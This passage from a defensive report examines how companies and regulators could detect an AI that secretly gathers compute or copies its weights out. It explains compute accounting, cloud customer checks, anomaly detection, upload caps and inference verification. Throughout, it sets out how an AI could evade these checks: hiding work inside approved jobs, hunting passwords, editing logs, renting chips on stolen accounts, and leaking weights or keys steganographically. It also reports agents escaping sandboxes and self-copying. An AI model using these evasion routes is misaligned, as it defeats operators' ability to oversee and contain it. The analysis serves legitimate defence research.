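In an agreement between states, the owner of a data centre might itself be cheating, and it has secrets to protect from the inspectors. Much of the complexity in Cankaya's design comes from this mutual distrust. A company checking its own machines avoids it and can simply compare the jobs it approved with the programs that are running.

But the AI might need only a few dozen chips for a few days, and it would probably use them to run extra copies of itself rather than to train a new model. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would correctly label those copies as "not training", which wouldn't help the company find them. The company would instead have to match every running copy of a model to an approved job.

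Even that would fail if the AI did its unauthorised work inside an approved job. Cankaya considers forbidden work by an approved model the hardest violation to detect, and inside an AI company the suspect would normally be an approved model. For example, an agent assigned to repair a program could spend half its time looking for passwords. The company's accounts would still balance, because the job, the model and the chips would all be recorded.

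In the Hugging Face attack, the agents ran on chips that OpenAI had assigned to its hacking tests, so compute accounting would probably have found little or nothing missing at OpenAI. It might have worked better for the ROME agent, because mining cryptocurrency is a different kind of work from the training that agent's chips were supposed to be doing.

The method is most useful against an AI that secretly trains a successor from scratch, because this would take many chips for a long time. An AI could instead adjust its own weights using LoRA and mix the training with ordinary inference. The classifier was worst at detecting this kind of disguise, though in the experiment the person hiding the training also knew how the classifier worked.

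An AI might also alter the accounts. Job records and chip readings pass through software, so an agent with administrator rights on a machine could change them or replay readings from a day of low use. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need readings protected in hardware, a digital signature on each reading, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Without these, a company that suspects its AI would rely partly on records that the AI can edit.

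Electricity meters are a fairly simple safeguard. A company can put them on a separate network that no agent can reach and compare their readings with the chips' own. A server that draws full power while recorded as idle needs an explanation. An AI would have to get into the separate network or persuade someone to tamper with the meters to defeat this check. But the meters help only when a server is recorded as idle, because a busy server draws a lot of power whether or not its work is authorised.

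### Splitting the work into small pieces

Some people split a large bank deposit into smaller ones so that the bank won't report it. Seferis and Fist examine the equivalent in AI, which they call compute structuring. A developer could divide a training run into several shorter runs, each continuing from the weights the last one produced. It could spread the run over several accounts or cloud companies at once. It could also disguise the run as something else, such as a weather simulation.

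Under one proposal, cloud companies would check each job's total operations, its operations per second and the rate at which its servers exchange data. A job that exceeds all three thresholds would count as training, and one that exceeds only some would count as possible training. The cloud company would then add up a customer's suspicious jobs if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total is large enough, someone would investigate. To catch training runs split between cloud companies, the companies would have to share this information with each other or with a regulator.

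Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a training job can add activity but can't remove the computing that training requires. This is plausible for large training runs, but they reason from assumptions and did not test the rules on real cloud data. They say the rules clearly fail in one case, when the separate parts of a training run hardly need to communicate. Researchers have already cut this communication by a factor of about 500, though only for small models on four servers.

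Extra copies of an AI would fit this exception well, because each copy can work without exchanging training data with the others. With the same speed and efficiency as before, one copy on eight chips would take about eight years to reach the proposed single-job threshold of around 10^24 operations. The rules would therefore miss even a large number of copies, which is understandable because Seferis and Fist wrote them to detect training.

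They also assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can support the largest training runs, which makes it practical to share reports. But an AI that needs only one server at a time could rent from many smaller companies.

### Checks on cloud customers

If an AI rents chips from another company, its developer's accounts won't show them. The cloud company is then in the best position to notice, and what it can notice depends partly on what it knows about its customers. Cloud companies already collect names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses, according to Seferis and Fist, but an AI using a stolen account would have all of these.

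In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their customers, much as banks do. The proposal would also have required the companies to report foreign customers who used their services to train large AI models. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024) explains that foreign hackers had been renting American servers, sometimes through resellers who generally didn't keep track of who their customers were.

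The newest American rule is instead meant to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in other countries. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and the government is accepting comments until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings.

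Suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether they have such customers. A refusal to answer is a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that suppliers and operators may also have to find out who their customers' customers are. Existing contracts may not entitle them to this information.

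Parts of the rule may not survive. The Commerce Department previously advised that providing computing power as a service did not fall under its export regulations, and the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority, has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether the department has the legal power to impose every part of the rule.

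The rule would do little to expose an AI renting chips. It depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on whether a person is using the account, so an AI with a stolen account at an American company would raise no concern. The threshold is also high for this purpose, at 12 million units on the government's scale of chip performance. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough to run 95 copies of a large model at eight chips per copy.

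More thorough identity checks could still slow an AI down. The need for a phone number did so in one of Anthropic's incidents, though a more capable agent might have paid for a number or persuaded a person to help. An AI that breaks into someone else's server, as the copies in Palisade's experiment did, goes through no customer check. The server's owner would have to notice that its chips were doing work it had not ordered.

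## Watching networks, credentials and outgoing data

To run on someone else's chips, an AI has to reach them over a network and usually has to log in. Companies already record connections and logins and search the records for human intruders. The same searches could reveal an AI that is gaining access to more systems or sending data out. Copying a large model's weights is the easiest of these steps to measure.

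### Anomaly detection, step by step

Anomaly detection means flagging activity that departs from a system's normal pattern. A company first spends some weeks recording normal activity, such as which machines each server contacts, how much data it sends out, and when and from where each account logs in. Software then scores new activity by how far it departs from this record, and raises an alarm for someone to investigate when a score exceeds a threshold the company has chosen.

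Suppose a server sends out 40 gigabytes on an average day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of 5 gigabytes. If the daily amounts follow a bell curve, a company with 1,000 such servers that sets its alarm threshold three standard deviations above the average will get one or two false alarms a day. With a threshold of four, it will get about one a month, but an intruder could take up to 20 gigabytes from a server on an average day without setting off the alarm. Real traffic has more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, because people launch products and move backups.

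The table gives an illustrative example of each sign that matters most for an AI collecting resources.

| Sign | Normal pattern | Departure | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| New connection | A server contacts a few internal machines | It contacts an unknown address outside the company | An engineer installed a new tool |
| Permission request | An agent asks to read one project's files | It asks for administrator rights over the network | Its task has changed |
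| Key used from the wrong place | Office computers use a key on weekdays | Someone uses it at night from a rented server abroad | An employee is travelling |
| Large outgoing transfer | A server sends out 40 gigabytes a day | It sends out 600 gigabytes in an hour | Someone is moving a backup |

A company can avoid some of this guesswork by blocking every connection it hasn't approved. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes such a policy for outgoing connections, along with tools that detect unusual logins. An attempt to reach an unapproved address is a clearer sign under this policy, because approved work shouldn't need that address. But approved routes can also be misused. In 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package store they had permission to use.

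### How long intruders stay hidden

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins around the world. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a program that hides on network equipment, remained for nearly 400 days in some cases. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such a long intrusion, they can no longer find out how the intruder got in.

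Mandiant (2026) attributes the overall rise largely to intruders who stay in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, which usually lack standard monitoring. Anomaly detection can't flag anything on a machine that keeps no records. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of the cases, up from 43 per cent. All these figures exclude undiscovered intrusions.

Some intruders don't need to stay long. Criminals who break into a network often hand it over to a second group, and the median time before the handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Detecting an intruder within two weeks might be good enough against an AI that needs months to prepare, but it would be too late against one that copies itself between servers within hours, as the models in Palisade's experiment did.

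Kutscher describes attackers who steal long-lived login tokens and keys from one software supplier and use them to enter its customers' systems. He advises companies to look for unusual behaviour, such as odd uses of these tokens, because lists of known malicious programs and addresses go out of date too quickly.

A misused key can be especially hard to notice when the people using it already work with the system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. They used the models, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, for work outside their assignments. Nobody took any weights. The route stayed open for several weeks until Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026, and Anthropic then contained the problem within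 90 minutes.

A company can make credential misuse easier to spot by requiring extra steps for legitimate use. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. Any access without a matching approval is suspicious, even if it comes from the usual office at the usual time. An AI could still try to persuade both the employee and the approver.

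### What is normal for an agent?

Anomaly detection works fairly well for employees because they work at certain hours, from a few places, on tasks that change slowly. An agent may exist for an hour and do something that nobody at the company has tried before. Thousands of agents may share one account, and the model they run on may be replaced before the company has learned its habits. Agents also search for files, open connections and ask for permissions as part of their normal work.

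A company can limit what its agents can do, so that fewer departures from expected behaviour are possible and those that occur are easier to recognise. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation for programs that run AI-written code, fewer permanent permissions and better security logs.

Monitoring can also check what an agent is doing, rather than whether its activity is unusual. OpenAI's new system first runs simple detectors on a model's internal activity, then passes anything worrying to automated investigators that use more computing to examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the whole system uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors.

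Such monitoring is also incomplete. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its automatic review of internal coding agents covered at least 10 per cent of most users' prompts. The review did not cover every internal use of its models, and Anthropic had not tested the system from end to end.

### Why copying weights is the easiest step to measure

Of the steps an AI might take on a network, copying a leading model's weights out of a data centre is the most like moving warheads out of storage. The weights take up a great deal of space, and anyone who wants to run the model elsewhere needs nearly all of them. A company can count the bytes leaving its data centre without knowing what they contain or why someone is sending them. A password is harder to spot because it fits in one line of text, and a request for more permissions may look like any other.

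Consider a model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each. It takes up 10^12 bytes, or one terabyte. A byte has eight bits, so the file has 8 × 10^12 bits, and

time to copy = 8 × 10^12 bits ÷ speed in bits per second

At 10 gigabits (10^10 bits) a second, the copy takes 800 seconds. At 10 megabits (10^7 bits) a second, it takes 800,000.

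| Speed of outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | About 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | About 2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | About 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | About 9 days |

Nobody could organise a response in 13 minutes, but a security team should be able to act within nine days. A cap on the speed of outgoing data therefore gives people time to respond, much as Podvig and Serrat's plan for central warhead stores would. They may still not respond in time, because nine days is less than the median of 14 days that intruders in Mandiant's data went undetected.

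The calculation holds only if the cap applies to the whole data centre. If 10,000 servers could each send 10 megabits a second through separate connections, together they could send the file in 80 seconds.

An attacker could also shrink the file first. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, estimated that compression designed for theft could make weights up to 16 times smaller with little loss of quality. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied the same threat. A 16-fold reduction would cut nine days to about 14 hours, though the saving might be smaller for weights that already take up only one byte each. Some models are also several times larger than one terabyte, so they would take longer to transfer.

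### How low can a cap go?

Ryan Greenblatt proposed capping outgoing data in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* in 2024. He thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that limiting uploads and compressing models' responses would be a useful defence, even without strong guarantees.

A company that sells access to its model can't set its cap on outgoing data below what its customers need. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026), a post about research by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces one terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. A cap just high enough for that text would let an attacker take the model in about a day. One reader objected that customers would notice if stolen weights used the whole connection and their requests failed for 24 hours, so a cautious attacker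 could use only the spare capacity, which might be much less. The post agrees, but notes that an attacker who gets the whole model out in one operation doesn't care about being caught.

Compressing the text would allow a lower cap. Software can use a language model to predict the next word and give likely words very short codes, which reduces ordinary chatbot text to about a tenth of its size. One terabyte a day would then become 100 gigabytes, which just fits under a cap of 10 megabits a second. The researchers also tried having a small model outside the barrier revise its answer after asking the large model ten yes-or-no questions. This needs only ten bits of outgoing data, but it fixed 7 to 38 per cent of the small model's wrong answers on harder tests, so it isn't ready for customers.

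Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary" and experimental limits on the speed of data leaving the systems that hold its model weights. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of the company. It also said that planning the limits had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems. Its February 2026 report said the limits would also make it harder for Claude Opus 4.6 to copy itself out, and that employees who watch for jobs sending unusual amounts of data would probably notice an attempt. Neither document gives the maximum speed allowed, so outsiders can't work out how long a copy would take.

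OpenAI's public statements are less specific. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes the company as relying partly on "egress controls" (controls on outgoing data), which might or might not include a speed limit. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement describes keeping risky work off the internet but doesn't mention a speed limit.

### Checking responses for hidden data

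Even a well-guarded data centre has to send out the model's responses, and an attacker could hide pieces of the weights in them. Hiding a message inside something that looks innocent is called steganography. For example, if two words fit a sentence equally well, one could stand for 0 and the other for 1. The sentence would read normally, but a partner outside could recover the bit.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a way to detect the theft of model weights. They assume that an attacker fully controls the server that produces the responses and is working with a customer who receives them.

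Their method relies on how language models write. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words (unrelated to login tokens). At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the process and should get the same response. If an attacker changes some tokens to carry a message, the response won't match the repeated one.

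To run the check, the company logs every prompt, response and seed. A separate, trusted server recomputes a random selection of the responses, and the security team investigates any that differ too much from the logged versions. Recomputing a response takes less server time than generating it, because the trusted server can process the whole text at once instead of one token at a time. As with job records in compute accounting, a random sample of a few hundred responses is usually enough to include a false one.

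Honest responses don't always match exactly, because chips round their calculations and the order in which they add numbers depends on their workload. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. In the researchers' experiments, this could happen at about 2 per cent of tokens. The trusted server therefore has to accept a few alternatives at those tokens while rejecting unlikely ones, and an attacker can hide data there.

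This leads to the bound on leakage. If the trusted server would accept only one token at some point in a response, the attacker has no choice and can send nothing. If it would accept two, the attacker can send one bit, and if it would accept eight, three bits. In general,

maximum leakage = sum over all tokens of log2(number of acceptable tokens)

Without a check, the attacker could choose from the model's whole vocabulary and send about 16 bits with each token. The bound holds for any encoding the attacker uses, as long as the attacker avoids detection.

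Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and responses of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could leak less than 0.5 per cent of what would be possible without the check, or about 0.08 bits a token. Stealing a one-terabyte model through responses totalling one terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

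The false alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives it as below 1 per cent, while its list of contributions gives 0.01 per cent, as does *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter*, an online discussion of the method. The difference matters because the rate applies to individual tokens. If false alarms occur independently, about 5 per cent of honest 500-token responses would contain at least one at a rate of 0.01 per cent, compared with more than 99 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent.

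The guarantee also holds only if the logs are complete, the attacker cannot choose the seeds or predict which responses the company will check, and there is no other way to send data out. An AI with administrator rights might be able to break some of these conditions, so it must not have access to the trusted server or the logs.

The method has a more basic limitation when the suspect is the model itself. It detects tampering with the server, but it can't flag words the unaltered model would have produced anyway, because the trusted server would produce them too. An AI that breaks into the server and changes its own responses is therefore easier to catch than one that reads its weights through an ordinary tool and writes them out in code.

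### Raising an alarm after any response

Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens and leave each company to decide how to combine the scores over time. A patient attacker could leak so little in each response that no single response looks suspicious. A company that keeps checking will also eventually get a false alarm by chance.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found a way to combine weak evidence without this problem. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also worked on the earlier method. The new system keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each response, it multiplies the score by a number above 1 if the response contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and otherwise by a number no greater than 1. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200.

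To choose these numbers, the researchers first measure how often such mismatches occur in responses known to be honest. If the rate is at most 10 per cent, the system could multiply the score by 5.5 after a mismatch and by 0.5 otherwise. The average multiplier for honest traffic is then at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Four mismatches in a row would raise it from 1 to more than 900.

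The score behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching £200, however long he plays. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 0.5 per cent over the system's whole life. The researchers allow another 0.5 per cent for errors in measuring honest traffic, for a total of 1 per cent. The real system averages seven such scores, each with a different standard for which mismatches count.

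The tests used four open models and, for each setting, 1,000 sequences of 250 responses resampled from a fixed set. When the attacker couldn't see the seed, the system caught every attack sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. It raised no false alarms on honest sequences.

An attacker who knows the seed can work out where near-ties will occur and hide data only there. The table shows how often the system detected this attacker within 250 responses at three leakage rates.

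| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 bits a token: 0% | 0.018 bits: 46% | 0.036 bits: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 bits a token: 0% | 0.024 bits: 0% | 0.046 bits: 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 bits a token: 6% | 0.026 bits: 100% | 0.047 bits: 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 bits a token: 0% | 0.017 bits: 0% | 0.030 bits: 0% |

The system almost completely missed the leaks from OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both models use only part of their weights for each token, and their honest responses contained more mismatches that were hard to explain by rounding, which made leaks easier to hide. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

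They also tried the 2025 scoring rule as a simple alarm that goes off at the first token it rates as dangerous. It flagged nearly all the honest sequences and missed the attacker who couldn't see the seed. The earlier work didn't recommend using the rule this way, so this isn't quite a fair test of it, but the result shows how much detection depends on combining the evidence well.

The new guarantee holds only if future traffic resembles the honest traffic used for the measurements. New software or a different mix of prompts may require new measurements. If someone has tampered with the server before the company takes the measurements, the system will treat the resulting leak as normal.

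The leaks it missed would still be a very slow way to steal a large model. At 0.03 bits a token, leaking the one-terabyte model would take 8 × 10^12 ÷ 0.03, or about 270 trillion tokens. A reader of the text-compression post estimated that Google's models were writing around 100 trillion tokens a month in July 2025. At that rate, an attacker would have had to tamper with everything they wrote for nearly three months. Traffic has probably grown since then, and compression would help the attacker, but this would still be much harder than copying a file in 13 minutes.

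### Small secrets, public weights and an AI that stays

By the same arithmetic, small secrets have little protection. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key at 0.03 bits per token would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 responses of 500 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say that slow leaks of this kind can still carry small secrets. A cap on outgoing data doesn't help either, because a password is far smaller than a single photograph. A company can reduce the damage by replacing keys often and limiting what each one gives access to.

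An AI that runs on public weights has nothing large to take from its developer. It might add a few changes of its own, but the extra weights for these can take up as little as 10 to 200 megabytes, and even 200 megabytes would pass through a 10-megabit-per-second cap in under three minutes. Checking responses also doesn't stop someone from training a new model to imitate the old one, because the training uses genuine responses.

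None of these limits affects an AI that stays on its developer's machines, because it can start unapproved agents there without sending any data out. The company would have to detect this activity from logins between its own machines, requests for permissions and records of what its chips are running. Thousands of legitimate agents may be leaving similar traces.
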